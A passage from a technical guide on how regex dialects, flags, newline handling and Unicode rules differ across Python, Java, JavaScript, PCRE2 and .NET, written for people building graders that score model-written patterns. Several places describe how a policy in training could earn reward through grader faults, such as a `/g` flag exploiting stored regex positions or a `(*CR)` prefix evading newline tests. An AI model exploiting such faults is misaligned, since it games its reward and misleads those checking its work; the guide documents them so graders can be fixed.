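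Dialects also differ on whether `^` matches after a final newline. In multiline mode, Python matches `^` after every newline, including one that ends the string. For compatibility with Perl, PCRE2 does not match it after a final newline unless the program sets `PCRE2_ALT_CIRCUMFLEX`. Java does not match it there either. On `12345\n`, a multiline search for `^$`, which programmers use to find blank lines, finds an empty line after the newline in Python but nothing in PCRE2 or Java. The pattern and the string are therefore a difference witness even though both set-ups have multiline mode on.

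Multiline mode can also change which text a search returns. According to the Python documentation, a search for `foo.$` in `foo1\nfoo2\n` normally finds `foo2`, but in multiline mode it finds `foo1`. A grader that checks only whether the pattern matched gives the same result in both modes, so if the target extracts text, the grader also has to compare the matched text.

### Symbols for the true end

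`\Z` and `\z` also vary between dialects, which complicates the usual advice to replace `$` with a symbol that always means the true end of the string. The table below shows the result of searching `12345\n` for `[0-9]{5}` followed by each symbol. The correct result is "rejects" because a newline follows the digits.

| Symbol | Python 3.14 and later | Python 3.13 and earlier | Perl, PCRE2, PHP, Java, .NET, Ruby | Go, Rust |
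|---|---|---|---|---|
| `$` | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| `\Z` | rejects | rejects | accepts | does not compile |
| `\z` | rejects | does not compile | rejects | rejects |

In Perl, `\Z` matches at the end of the string or just before a final newline, as a permissive dollar does outside multiline mode, while `\z` matches only at the very end. In a list of Perl examples from O'Reilly, `/\Arobot\Z/` matches both `robot` and `robot\n`, while `/\Arobot\z/` matches only `robot`. Python's `\Z` behaves like Perl's `\z`.

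Python's `\Z` comes from a mistake in an early version of PCRE. Perl 5 already had both `\Z` and `\z` when it came out in 1994. PCRE 0.95 gave `\Z` the strict meaning, and Python based its syntax on that version. PCRE 2.0 then corrected `\Z` and added `\z`, but Python kept the old meaning.

In 2025 the group that maintains POSIX tried to bring the dialects together by asking Python to accept `\z` as another name for `\Z`. msbrown's *Proposal*, posted to Python's discussion forum on the group's behalf, explained that `\A` and `\z` were already the most widely shared anchors. Python's developers agreed, and CPython's *Support \z as a synonym for \Z in regular expressions* added `\z` in version 3.14. The same change removed `z` from the letters that Python's tests expected to cause an error after a backslash.

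Larson (2026), in *Use “\A...\z”, not “^...$” with Python regular expressions*, now recommends `\A...\z` to Python programmers. The advice suits programs that run on Python 3.14 or later, but a grader on 3.13 cannot compile such a pattern and would give it no credit, although it is correct on the target. Code that has to run on both versions can still use `\Z`. One participant in the forum discussion suggested deprecating `\Z` in 3.16 or 3.17 at the earliest, and argued that removing it would be safer than giving it Perl's meaning, because many people would go on using it from memory.

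The POSIX group also added `\A` and `\z` to its own extended syntax in 2025, but not all existing C libraries support them yet. *Regular Expression Buffer Boundaries for ECMAScript* (2026), a draft from TC39, the committee that maintains the JavaScript specification, would add `\A`, `\z` and `\Z` to JavaScript. WebKit's *Release Notes for Safari Technology Preview 251* list support for the proposal in a test version of Safari.

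The new JavaScript symbols work only in Unicode-aware mode, which is turned on by the `u` or `v` flag. MDN's *Buffer boundary assertion* recommends staying with `^` and `$` in most cases, because more engines support them and they already match only at the start and end of the string when the `m` flag is off. JavaScript's `\Z`, like Perl's, also matches just before a final newline, so MDN's example `/%%EOF\Z/u` accepts `%%EOF` at the end of a file with or without a newline after it. The pattern `\A[0-9]{5}\Z` therefore rejects a trailing newline in Python but accepts one in JavaScript if the engine supports the new symbols and the `u` flag is set. Older engines fail to compile the pattern with that flag, and without the flag every engine treats `\Z` as a plain Z.

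When a task requires one pattern for several of these dialects, `(?![\s\S])` can replace the end symbol. It is a negative lookahead, which succeeds only if the text that follows does not match the pattern inside it. Since `[\s\S]` matches any character, including a newline, the lookahead succeeds only at the very end of the string. `^[0-9]{5}(?![\s\S])` therefore rejects `12345\n` in Python, PCRE2, PHP, Perl, Java, .NET, Ruby and JavaScript, whatever the version or multiline setting. To anchor the start of the string, `^` still requires multiline mode to be off, and in Ruby `\A` must replace it. Go, Rust's `regex` and POSIX have no lookahead, but their ordinary `$` matches only at the very end of the string when multiline mode is off.

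### Line ends other than a newline

Windows text files end each line with a carriage return (`\r`) and a newline (`\n`). A Python search for `^\d{5}$` in `12345\r\n` fails because the carriage return comes between the last digit and the newline. Java's `find` succeeds because Java treats `\r\n` as a single line ending. Java also treats a lone `\r` and the Unicode characters U+0085, U+2028 and U+2029 as line endings, unless the `UNIX_LINES` flag limits it to `\n`.

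A Python grader with only `12345\r` among its negatives would therefore pass a pattern that accepts that string in Java. Adding `12345\n` to the negatives catches `^\d{5}$` in both languages, provided the grader searches. To check how the Java program handles a carriage return, the grader has to run Java.

JavaScript treats `\n`, `\r`, U+2028 and U+2029 as line terminators, but they affect `$` only when the `m` flag is set. With the flag, `^\d{5}$` accepts `12345\r`, which Python's multiline search rejects.

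PCRE2 has six newline conventions, including `\n` alone, `\r` alone, the pair `\r\n` and any Unicode line end. The convention can be set in the program or at the start of the pattern, and the pattern's setting overrides the program's. Starting a pattern with `(*CR)` makes a carriage return the only line end, so `(*CR)^\d{5}$` accepts `12345\r` and rejects `12345\n`. `(*NUL)^\d{5}$` accepts five digits followed by a NUL character, the zero byte that ends a string in C.

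Few people write such patterns by accident, but a policy could find one during training. If `12345\n` is the only negative string with a line ending, both patterns pass the grader even though their `$` is still permissive. A PCRE2 grader can prevent this by rejecting any pattern that begins with one of the newline settings, unless the task requires it.

### A full match hides the permissive dollar

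With the pattern `^\d{5}$`, Python's `re.search` and `re.fullmatch` give different results only on `12345\n`. If the grader calls `re.fullmatch` and the target calls `re.search`, the pattern passes every test but accepts the trailing newline when the target runs it.

With a permissive dollar, a pattern behaves differently under the two calls even when it has both anchors in the right place, so adding `^` and `$` is not the complete fix it seemed to be in the previous section. CPython's tests confirm that `re.fullmatch` is strict, requiring it to reject `abc\n` for both `abc$` and `(?m)abc$`. A full match hides the effects of both the permissive dollar and multiline mode, because `^` and `$` consume no characters and so cannot cover a newline or any text on another line.

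A grader that builds its own full match can be too strict or too lenient about a trailing newline. Wrapping a Python pattern as `\A(?:p)\Z` has the same effect as `re.fullmatch`, so it hides the fact that a `$` at the end of p can match before a trailing newline. Wrapping it as `^(?:p)$` allows a trailing newline even if p doesn't. The bare pattern `\d{5}` then accepts `12345\n` in the grader but not in a target that calls `re.fullmatch`, and the model loses credit for a fault in the grader.

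The method described earlier for an unknown target avoids the problem because it tests positive strings with a full match and negative strings with a search. With `12345\n` as a negative string, `^\d{5}$` fails the check because the search finds a match, while `\A\d{5}\Z` passes.

### OpenSSF's Java test

The same mistake led OpenSSF to the wrong conclusion about Java. In its rationale, OpenSSF states that Java's dollar is strict in every implementation it tried, and suggests that Oracle's Java 21 documentation, which describes a permissive dollar, is wrong.

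The evidence was a small test program by Nikita Koselev, who ran it in April and May 2024. It checked whether `x$` matches `x\n` on Java 8 and 21 under Ubuntu and on Java 8 and 17 under Windows. The result was false every time. But the program called `testString.matches(pattern)`, which requires the pattern to match the whole string. The pattern `x$` can consume only the `x`, so the call returns false on any version or system, whether or not `$` can match before a final newline.

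A Java 8 user reported to OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, that `find()` returned true and `matches()` returned false for the same pattern and string. The user could not tell whether the documentation or the implementation was wrong. At the time, `$` was documented as matching only at the end of the entire input, and OpenJDK closed the report as "Not an Issue".

A later report to OpenJDK traced the behavior to Perl and pointed out that a comment in Java's source code described it correctly, although the public documentation did not. At least three earlier reports had raised the same point. (The later report's printed example uses `\z` and would find only one match. Replacing `\z` with `$` gives the two matches the report describes.)

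OpenJDK's *Document the default behavior of '$' in regular expressions correctly* updated the Java 20 specification to state that `$` also matches just before a line terminator at the end of the input. The entry describes this as "long standing behavior" and notes that only the specification changed, not the code. Java 8 and Java 21 therefore treat `x\n` the same way, and the difference OpenSSF noticed was in how completely the documentation described `$`.

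OpenSSF's page contradicts itself, because its summary table lists Java's dollar as permissive. Its advice to use `\z` in Java in case the dollar is permissive holds up either way. Anyone building a grader can learn from how the test went wrong. Testing an anchor directly requires a search, which in Java means `Pattern.compile("x$").matcher("x\n").find()`.

### Two validators that accepted a newline

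Several built-in validators in Django, a Python web framework, had this fault. Their patterns used `$` where they needed `\Z`, according to Django's *Security releases issued*, the advisory for CVE-2015-5144. The email validator was the most serious case, but the fault also affected the validators for URLs, IPv4 addresses and slugs (the short names in a page's URL).

The value was dangerous if a website later put it in a header of an email or web response. Headers are written one to a line, and a blank line marks where they end. If a program puts an address with a trailing newline into a header and then adds its own line break, it creates a blank line, and any headers it writes next become part of the message body. Django calls this kind of attack header injection. Its own functions for sending mail and web responses reject newlines in headers, so only sites that built messages in other ways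 were at risk.

Since version 1.6, Django's form fields for web addresses, IPv4 addresses and slugs had stripped whitespace from the input before validating it, so a newline never reached the pattern. The fault appeared only when a program called a validator directly, and a developer who tested through a form would not have seen it. Django released fixes in versions 1.4.21, 1.7.9 and 1.8.3 and suggested that sites also check their stored data for unexpected newlines.

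Nine years later the PHP framework Symfony fixed the same fault in its validator. An input ending in a newline could get past a validator whose pattern used `$`, according to the project's advisory for CVE-2024-50343, reproduced in OSV's *Symfony has an incorrect response from Validator when input ends with `\n`* (2024). The advisory rates the severity as low. The fixed versions are 5.4.43, 6.4.11 and 7.1.4.

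Django wrote the faulty patterns itself, so it could replace `$` with `\Z`. Symfony's patterns come from developers who use the framework, so Symfony now adds PHP's `D` modifier when it runs them. This fixes existing patterns without anyone editing them, but under PHP's rules the modifier does not help patterns that use multiline mode or end in `\Z`.

Symfony's fix also means that a pattern's behavior can change even when PHP and PCRE stay the same. The pattern `^\d{5}$` accepts `12345\n` under Symfony 7.1.3 but not under 7.1.4. If the pattern will run in a framework's validator, a grader that copies only the PHP version and the visible flags can still get this string wrong. The grader should call the validator itself, or at least record the framework's version and copy the flags it adds.

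### Test strings that lose their newline

A developer can know all this, put `12345\n` among the negative strings, and still never test it. Many graders keep their test strings in a text file with one string per line, so no string can contain a newline. If the developer types the digits and then an extra line break, the file holds `12345` and an empty string.

The strings the grader tests then depend on how it reads the file. In Python, `splitlines()` removes the line breaks, so `^\d{5}$` and `\A\d{5}\Z` give the same results on every string and receive the same score.

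Looping over the file directly is worse, because Python, like Perl, then keeps the newline at the end of each line. The positive string `12345` reaches the engine as `12345\n`. A search with `^\d{5}$` accepts it, and the pattern earns full reward. A search with `\A\d{5}\Z` rejects every positive string, except perhaps the last one if the file doesn't end in a newline. Training with this grader would therefore push the policy away from the strict pattern and toward the faulty, permissive `^\d{5}$`.

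Stripping whitespace causes trouble even if the file format can store a newline. Suppose the tests are in JSON, which writes a newline inside a string as `\n`, and the grader calls `strip()` on each string before matching. The negative string `12345\n` becomes `12345`, which is one of the positives, so no pattern can pass both tests. A developer who sees every answer fail on that string may conclude that the label is wrong and delete the test, which was meant to catch patterns that accept a trailing newline.

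Escaping can also corrupt the test string. If a script writes `12345\\n` into the JSON file, the grader receives the digits, a backslash and the letter n. Every sensible pattern rejects that string, so the test passes without checking how the pattern handles a newline. Checking the length catches the mistake, because the intended string has six characters and this one has seven. The Java user who reported the difference between `find()` and `matches()` had a similar difficulty. The bug site mangled the newline in an earlier version of the report, and nobody at OpenJDK could tell what the problem was.

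Testing the program by hand does not help much either. A browser removes line breaks from a single-line text field, so someone typing into the form cannot send `12345\n`. A script that contacts the server directly can. Command-line tests with `grep` have the same limit, since `grep` splits its input into lines before applying the pattern.

Some targets strip their input, as Django's form fields did, and for them a `$` that also matches before a final newline is harmless. The grader should then strip the test strings in the same way and at the same point. Python's `strip()`, for example, removes spaces and tabs at both ends as well as newlines. If the target does not strip its input, the grader has to pass each string to the engine exactly as the test author wrote it.

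## Setting the case, Unicode and other flags

Even when a test string reaches the engine intact, the result can be wrong if the pattern arrives without its flags. Many languages keep flags outside the pattern. JavaScript and PHP programmers write `/abc/i`, where the slashes enclose the pattern and the `i` makes the match ignore case, while Python programmers pass `re.IGNORECASE` to the function that compiles `abc`.

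### Flags outside the pattern

Suppose the task is to accept the word abc in any mixture of capitals and small letters, and the model answers `/abc/i`. A Python grader might treat the answer in three ways:

| What the grader does | `abc` | `ABC` |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles the whole answer, slashes included | rejects | rejects |
| Removes the slashes and the flag | accepts | rejects |
| Removes them and sets `re.IGNORECASE` | accepts | accepts |

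Only the last grader credits a correct answer. Training with the second grader would push the policy toward clumsy patterns such as `[Aa][Bb][Cc]`, which need no flag.

The opposite fault is to set `re.IGNORECASE` for every pattern in the grader when the target does not set it. If the task is to accept names in either case, `^[a-z]+$` passes the grader but rejects `Admin` in the target. The same pattern would work in the target for a task that accepts only lowercase letters, but it loses credit if `ADMIN` is among the negatives, because the grader's flag makes it match.

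In an example from Microsoft's *Regular Expression Options*, the pattern `d \w+ \s` matches "Dogs " and "decidedly " in the text "Dogs are decidedly good pets." with one flag set to ignore case and another to ignore spaces in the pattern. Without the first flag it would match only "decidedly ", and without the second it would match nothing, because the spaces in the pattern would have to match spaces in the text.

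Copying the letters from one language to another is not enough, since some letters change their meaning:

| Letter | JavaScript | Python | Java | .NET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `i` | ignore case | ignore case | ignore case, ASCII letters only | ignore case |
| `s` | dot-all | dot-all | dot-all | dot-all |
| `x` | none | verbose | verbose | verbose |
| `u` | Unicode-aware mode | no effect on text patterns | Unicode rules for ignoring case | none |
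| `a` | none | ASCII classes | none | none |
| `U` | none | none | Unicode classes | none |

A grader that translates JavaScript's `iu` flags to Java's `(?iu)` gets roughly the intended case rules, but in Python `(?iu)` behaves exactly like `(?i)`.

### Inline flags

A model can avoid the transport problem by writing the flag inside the pattern, but engines differ in where they allow the flag and how much of the pattern it affects. The form `(?i)` doesn't mark where its effect ends, while `(?i:...)` applies only to the text inside its parentheses.

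| Engine | `(?i)abc` | `ab(?i)c` | `ab(?i:c)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python 3.11 and later | whole pattern ignores case | does not compile | only c ignores case |
| Python 3.6 to 3.10 | whole pattern ignores case | whole pattern ignores case | only c ignores case |
| Java, .NET, PCRE2 | whole pattern ignores case | only c ignores case | only c ignores case |
| Current JavaScript | does not compile | does not compile | only c ignores case |

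The middle column contains a difference witness that depends only on the flag's position. Searching the string ABC for `ab(?i)c` succeeds in Python 3.10, fails in Java, and cannot run in Python 3.11.

According to MDN's *Modifier*, JavaScript's form with parentheses, `(?i:...)`, has worked in all current browsers only since September 2025 and accepts only the letters `i`, `m` and `s`. A grader on an older JavaScript engine gives no credit to a pattern that uses this form, even if current browsers run it correctly.

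The parenthesized form can also switch a flag off. In Python, Java, .NET, PCRE2 and current JavaScript, `(?-i:[a-z]+)` rejects ADMIN even if the surrounding program sets ignore-case. A model can protect a pattern from an unexpected flag this way by adding six characters.

Some settings have no inline form. OpenJDK's *Class Pattern* lists two in Java, one of which turns the whole pattern into literal text. PCRE2, by contrast, lets a pattern choose how the engine reads the string. According to the manual page from PCRE2 (2024), `(*UTF)` at the start makes the engine read the text as Unicode, and `(*UCP)` makes `\d` and `\w` use Unicode properties. A program can forbid `(*UTF)` with the option `PCRE2_NEVER_UTF`. If the target forbids it and the grader does not, a pattern that begins with `(*UTF)` earns reward from the grader but fails to compile in the target.

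### How an engine ignores case

Letter case is simple in ASCII, because each of the 26 capitals has exactly one small letter, 32 places later in the character table. Some Unicode characters are less regular. The capital of the German ß is the pair SS. The Greek capital sigma, Σ, has two small forms, σ and ς. The long s (ſ, U+017F), which printers once used inside words, has the ordinary S as its capital. The Kelvin sign (K, U+212A), which looks like a capital K, has the ordinary k as its small letter.

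A regex engine can ignore case by using simple case mapping, which gives each character one capital and one small letter, or case folding, which replaces each character with a common form for comparison. Folding turns σ, ς and Σ into σ, the long s into s, and the Kelvin sign into k. Regex engines normally use simple folding, which replaces each character with a single character, so ß does not match SS.

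JavaScript uses a different rule depending on whether the `u` flag is set. PGXN's *regress 10248*, a copy of a test for V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, writes out the rule without `u` as a short function:

1. Convert the character to upper case.
2. If the result has more than one character, keep the original.
3. If the original lies outside ASCII and the result lies inside it, keep the original.
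4. Otherwise, use the upper-case character.

Two characters match if this procedure gives the same result for both. The long s converts to S, but the third step rejects that result because it would turn a non-ASCII character into an ASCII one. The Kelvin sign is already a capital, so it converts to itself, while k converts to the ordinary K. `/[a-z]/i` therefore matches neither the long s nor the Kelvin sign.

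Adding the `u` flag to `i` makes JavaScript use Unicode's simple case folding. According to TC39's specification, *text processing*, `/[a-z]/iu` then matches the long s (U+017F) and the Kelvin sign (U+212A), and the ohm sign (U+2126) matches `/[ω]/iu` but not `/[ω]/i`.

The table shows the result of a search for `[a-z]` with ignore-case on each character alone.

| Set-up | K (ordinary) | Kelvin sign | Long s |
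|---|---|---|---|
| Python, `re.IGNORECASE` | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Python, `re.IGNORECASE` and `re.ASCII` | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| JavaScript, `i` | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| JavaScript, `iu` | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| PCRE2, neither UTF nor UCP | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| PCRE2, UTF, with or without UCP | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Java, `CASE_INSENSITIVE` | accepts | rejects | rejects |

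When UCP is set without UTF, the result depends on how PCRE2 stores the text. In the 16-bit and 32-bit libraries, each of these two characters fits into one unit, and the Unicode case rules apply to it. The 8-bit library treats the Kelvin sign as three separate bytes, none of which is a letter from a to z, so it rejects the string. The PCRE2 manual also describes `PCRE2_EXTRA_CASELESS_RESTRICT`, which stops ASCII letters from matching characters outside ASCII. With that option, PCRE2 rejects both characters in UTF mode too.

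Python accepts two more characters that the other engines in the table reject by default. According to the documentation of Python's *re*, `[a-z]` with `IGNORECASE` matches the 52 ASCII letters and four others: the long s, the Kelvin sign, and the Turkish dotted capital İ and dotless small ı. PCRE2 treats each of these Turkish letters as equal only to itself unless the program asks for Turkish rules. In .NET, the machine's language settings can also affect the result unless the program sets the `CultureInvariant` option. Without that option, a grader on an American server and a target on a Turkish one can treat i and I differently even if their code is identical.

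These characters matter most when a program changes the text after checking it. For example, a site might check usernames in Python with `[a-z]+`, a full match and `IGNORECASE`, then compare names by converting them to upper case. It would accept "ſam" as a new name and then treat it as SAM, which may belong to someone else. For a blocklist, the narrower rule is dangerous. In JavaScript, `/<script/iu` matches `<ſcript` but `/<script/i` does not, and a later call to `toUpperCase` turns that text into `<SCRIPT`.

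Ignoring case also worsens the common mistake of starting a range with an uppercase letter and ending it with a lowercase one. The symbols `[`, `\`, `]`, `^`, `_` and the backtick lie between Z and a in character-code order. In TC39's example, `/[E-f]/i` matches every ASCII letter and all six symbols, whereas `/[E-F]/i` matches only the letters e and f in either case. The popular `[A-z]` also matches the six symbols, with or without the flag.

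### Digits, letters, spaces and word boundaries

The shorthand classes depend on a separate set of flags. In the table, "Unicode" means that a class matches characters from many scripts, and "ASCII" means that it matches only characters in the ASCII range.

| Set-up | `\d` | `\w` | `\s` | `\b` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, text strings | Unicode | Unicode | Unicode | Unicode |
| Python, `re.ASCII` | ASCII | ASCII | ASCII | ASCII |
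| JavaScript | ASCII | ASCII | Unicode | ASCII |
| PCRE2, default | ASCII | ASCII | ASCII | ASCII |
| PCRE2, UCP | Unicode | Unicode | Unicode | Unicode |
| Java 18 and earlier | ASCII | ASCII | ASCII | Unicode |
| Java 19 and later | ASCII | ASCII | ASCII | ASCII |
| Java, `UNICODE_CHARACTER_CLASS` | Unicode | Unicode | Unicode | Unicode |
| .NET | Unicode | Unicode | Unicode | Unicode |
| .NET, `ECMAScript` | ASCII | ASCII | ASCII | ASCII |

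PCRE2's documentation says that `\d`, `\s` and `\w` match only ASCII characters by default, even in UTF mode, apart from some extra characters under locale-specific matching. Only the UCP option widens them. JavaScript's `u` flag also does less than its name suggests. According to Bynens, the committee considered and rejected making `\d`, `\w` and `\b` more Unicode-aware under that flag. The one exception is that with `i` and `u` together, `\w` also matches the long s and the Kelvin sign, because they fold to ASCII letters.

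Two set-ups marked "Unicode" can still differ in which characters `\s` matches. In JavaScript, it matches U+FEFF, the invisible byte-order mark that some programs put at the start of a text file, but not the control character U+0085. The reverse is true in Python and .NET. A pattern that begins with `^\s*` to skip leading space can therefore accept the first line of a file in JavaScript and reject it in Python.

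Before Java 19, `\b` treated any Unicode letter or digit as part of a word, while `\w` covered only ASCII by default. OpenJDK's *Regex \b is not consistent with \w without UNICODE_CHARACTER_CLASS* called this an oversight and made both follow the same rule from Java 19. A search for `\bcaf\b` in "café" fails in Java 18 because the é counts as part of the word, so there is no boundary after the f. The search succeeds in Java 19 because the é no longer counts. OpenJDK acknowledged in the proposal that existing patterns might depend on the old behavior. A grader and a target that both use Java can therefore get different results on this string if one runs Java 18 and the other runs Java 19.

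### Five Devanagari digits

The pattern `^\d{5}$` shows what can go wrong when these flags aren't recorded. The string `१२३४५` contains the digits one to five in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. The task still requires five ASCII digits, so every set-up should reject this string.

| Engine | Default flags | Other flags |
|---|---|---|
| Python | accepts | rejects with `re.ASCII` |
| .NET | accepts | rejects with `ECMAScript` |
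| Java | rejects | accepts with `UNICODE_CHARACTER_CLASS` |
| PCRE2, 8-bit library | rejects | accepts with UTF and UCP together |
| JavaScript | rejects | still rejects with `u` or `v` |

PCRE2's 8-bit library needs both options to recognize the five Devanagari digits. Each digit takes three bytes, so without UTF the engine treats them as 15 separate characters, none of them a digit. With UTF alone, it reads five characters but still doesn't count them as digits.

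The engines that accept this string also accept a mixture such as `1२3४5`. Whether this causes harm depends on the program that receives the string. Python's `int` converts `१२३४५` to 12345, but JavaScript's `Number` returns NaN ("not a number"). A Python service can therefore accept the field and send it to a JavaScript service that cannot read it. According to the PCRE2 manual, some digits from other scripts also look exactly like ASCII digits, so someone reading a log may not notice them.

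`[0-9]{5}` matches only ASCII digits in every engine, whatever the flags. Setting a flag to get the same effect is more fragile, particularly in .NET. According to Microsoft's reference page, .NET's `ECMAScript` option raises an exception if combined with any option other than `IgnoreCase`, `Multiline` and `Compiled`. A developer who adds dot-all therefore gets an error before any string is tested. The negative test strings need to include at least one with digits from another script to show whether a model's pattern depends on these flags.

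### Code units and code points

Unicode assigns each character a number called a code point, such as U+0041 for A. JavaScript stores text in 16-bit code units, and a character above U+FFFF needs two of them. For example, the emoji 😀 (U+1F600) is one code point but two code units.

Without `u` or `v`, a JavaScript pattern works on code units. With either flag, it works on code points. TC39's example is the musical G clef (U+1D11E), which counts as one character in a pattern with the flag and as two without it. PCRE2 has a comparable choice between bytes and characters:

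| Set-up | `^.$` on 😀 | `^..$` on 😀 | `^.{4}$` on 😀 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, text strings | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| JavaScript, neither `u` nor `v` | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| JavaScript, `u` or `v` | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| PCRE2, 8-bit, default | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| PCRE2, 8-bit, UTF | accepts | rejects | rejects |

The difference affects any limit on length. A Python grader with the pattern `^.{1,10}$` accepts ten emoji, but a JavaScript form without `u` accepts only five. Even a count of code points can differ from the number of characters a reader sees. The family emoji 👨‍👩‍👧 consists of three people and two invisible joiners, so it has five code points and fails `^.$` under either `u` or `v`. Under `v`, `\p{RGI_Emoji}` can match such sequences whole.

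The `u` flag also makes JavaScript stricter about syntax. Without it, the engine ignores an unnecessary backslash, so `\d{3}\-\d{4}` matches a phone number such as 555-1234. With `u` or `v`, `\-` is a syntax error outside a character class. Other escapes compile in both modes but change meaning. `^\u{5}$` matches the string uuuuu without the flag and the control character U+0005 with it. `\p{L}` matches any letter with the flag and only the literal text p{L} without it.

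The `v` flag, which cannot be combined with `u`, reserves more punctuation inside square brackets so that patterns can subtract one class from another. `[a-z0-9_-]+` is therefore valid with `u` but an error with `v`, which requires a backslash before the final hyphen. The HTML standard compiles the `pattern` attribute with `v`, and browsers ignore a pattern that doesn't compile. A model's `[a-z0-9_-]+` can thus pass a grader that runs JavaScript without flags but leave the form field without validation. `[a-z0-9_\-]+` works with either flag.

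### Composed and decomposed letters

The letter é has two common forms in Unicode. The composed form is the single code point U+00E9, and the decomposed form is an ordinary e followed by U+0301, an accent that combines with the preceding letter. The two look the same on screen, but most engines compare code points, so a pattern with one form does not match a string with the other. For example, `^caf.$` matches "café" in the composed form but not in the decomposed form, where two code points follow the f.

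Shorthand classes also differ between dialects. Python's `\w` matches letters and digits but not accents encoded as separate code points, so `^\w+$` accepts the composed é and rejects the decomposed one. In .NET, `\w` includes such accents, according to Microsoft's *Character classes in regular expressions*, so the same pattern accepts both. In JavaScript, the pattern rejects both.

A decomposed letter in the pattern can be worse than one in the string. A question mark after the letter applies only to the accent, so `é?` requires an e and makes the accent optional. In square brackets, the two code points become two alternatives, so `^[é]$` accepts a plain e. A reviewer cannot see these problems by looking at the model's answer.

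Java's `CANON_EQ` flag treats the two forms as equal. OpenJDK's documentation warns that it may slow matching and carries "a moderate risk of memory exhaustion". It is also one of the two Java settings with no inline form, so a model cannot turn it on in the pattern. In other languages, the program has to normalize the text, converting it to one agreed form before matching. Microsoft's page recommends this for .NET, and Python provides `unicodedata.normalize` for it.

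Normalization can change other results from earlier in the test. The usual composed form, NFC, turns the Kelvin sign into an ordinary K but leaves the long s unchanged. A more aggressive form, NFKC, converts the long s to s and full-width digits to ASCII digits, but leaves Devanagari digits unchanged. The set-up should therefore specify whether normalization happens before or after matching. If a target checks a string against a blocklist before normalizing it to NFKC, a full-width `＜` gets past a pattern that looks for `<` and is then converted to `<`. A grader that normalizes first would not reveal this problem.

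Text editors and copying can silently convert "é" between its composed and decomposed forms. Test authors can guard against this by using escapes in the strings, `\u00e9` for the composed form and `e\u0301` for the decomposed one.

### Dot-all and verbose mode

The dot matches any character except a line ending, but engines differ on which characters count as line endings. In Python and .NET, the dot excludes only `\n`. In JavaScript it also excludes `\r`, U+2028 and U+2029, and Java adds U+0085 to that list. `^a.b$` therefore matches `a\rb` in Python and .NET but not in JavaScript or Java.

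Dot-all mode, which .NET calls `Singleline`, makes the dot match every character, including newlines. The comments in *RegexOptions.cs*, part of .NET's source code, define the option only by its effect on the dot, so it is not the opposite of multiline mode, and a program can set both.

Dot-all can make a safe check unsafe. Suppose a program accepts an email header if a search for `^Subject: .*$` succeeds, and an attacker sends `Subject: hi\nBcc: eve@example.com`. With default flags, the dot stops at the newline, `$` cannot match there because more text follows, and the search fails. In dot-all mode, `.*` runs across the newline to the end of the string, and the program accepts the extra header. Conversely, a blocklist that searches for `<script.*>` misses a tag with a line break inside it unless dot-all is on. Python's documentation recommends `(?s:.)` for matching any character regardless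 of flags, and `[\s\S]` does the same in engines that lack that form.

Verbose mode ignores ordinary spaces in a pattern. If a grader sets it for every pattern, `[A-Z]{2} [0-9]{5}` no longer matches "CA 90210" and matches "CA90210" instead. Verbose mode also treats `#` as the start of a comment. In `^#[0-9a-f]{6}$`, meant for a color code in a web page, this leaves only `^`, which matches every string in a search.

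In verbose mode, Python keeps a space inside square brackets but Java ignores it, so `a[ ,]b` matches "a b" in Python but not in Java. A backslash before the space works in both. JavaScript has no verbose mode, so if a model trained on Python writes a commented pattern, JavaScript either fails to compile it or treats the comment as text to match.

### JavaScript regexes that remember a position

JavaScript's `y` ("sticky") flag, like the `g` flag, makes a regex object store a position between calls. With `g`, the next match can begin at that position or later. With `y`, it must begin exactly there, so on a new object `y` acts as a prefix match. Both flags can change what `test` returns on the second call, although neither changes which strings the pattern describes.

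Developers have also had this problem outside graders. *Global regexes & .test()* (2023), a blog post, describes a program that used one global regex to recognize database commands that change data. When the program tested several DELETE statements, every other call returned true. Rousso (2020), in *Web Inspector*, reported the same fault in the developer tools of WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari. Four calls of `/script/gi` on the string "script" gave true, false, true, false, so the tools skipped one potential match after each successful one.

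If a grader reuses one regex object for `/^[0-9]{5}$/g` on four valid strings in a row, the results alternate between match and no match, so a correct pattern loses half its credit.

It can also reward a useless pattern, provided that the grader takes flags from the model's answer and the tests alternate between positives and negatives. Take `/^.+$/g`, which describes any single line that isn't empty:

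1. The positive string 12345 matches, and the stored position becomes 5.
2. The negative string 123456 fails, because the search starts at position 5 and `^` matches only at position 0. The failure resets the position.
3. The positive string 00000 matches, and the position becomes 5 again.
4. The negative string 12a45 fails for the same reason as 123456.

The pattern earns full reward even though a fresh object would accept all four strings. Unlike most mismatches in this section, this one doesn't depend on an unusual character. A policy could find it just by habitually ending patterns in `/g`, which is common in JavaScript because replacing every match in a text requires `g`.

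A grader that has to reuse a `RegExp` object can set its `lastIndex` property to 0 before every call. Removing `g` from the model's flags is safe when the grader only needs to know whether the pattern matches. Removing `y` is unsafe if the target runs the pattern with that flag, because a new `/[0-9]{5}/y` object rejects `x12345`, while the same pattern without `y` accepts it.

Python's compiled patterns store no position, so a Python grader can reuse them freely. In Java, a `Pattern` is also safe to reuse, but a `Matcher` stores its position, and each call to `find` continues from the previous match. A Java grader that calls `find` on the same `Matcher` once to write a log entry and again to compute the score can log a match but score the answer as a failure.

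## Checking the dialect: Python, PCRE, JavaScript and POSIX

Two engines can run the same pattern with the same match call and equivalent flags and still disagree, because their dialects differ. The difference shows in one of four ways:

- The pattern compiles in one dialect and causes an error in the other.
- One engine treats a special symbol as ordinary text.
- Both engines treat the symbol as special but give it different meanings.
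- Both give it the same meaning but get different results on some strings.

The table shows eight patterns in Python 3.14, PCRE2 10.43 or later, JavaScript and POSIX. POSIX has two dialects. Its extended syntax, which `grep -E` uses, looks much like the other dialects. In its basic syntax, which plain `grep` and `sed` use, `+`, parentheses and curly brackets are ordinary characters. "Undefined" means that the standard leaves the result to each library, so the only way to find out is to run the library that the target uses.

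| Pattern | Python | PCRE2 | JavaScript | JavaScript with `u` | POSIX extended | POSIX basic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[0-9]+` | digits | digits | digits | digits | digits | a digit and a plus sign |
| `[a-z]{,8}` | up to 8 letters | up to 8 letters | a letter, then `{,8}` | error | undefined | a letter, then `{,8}` |
| `[[:digit:]]` | two characters, such as `d]` | a digit | two characters, such as `d]` | error | a digit | a digit |
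| `[]]` | `]` | `]` | nothing | error | `]` | `]` |
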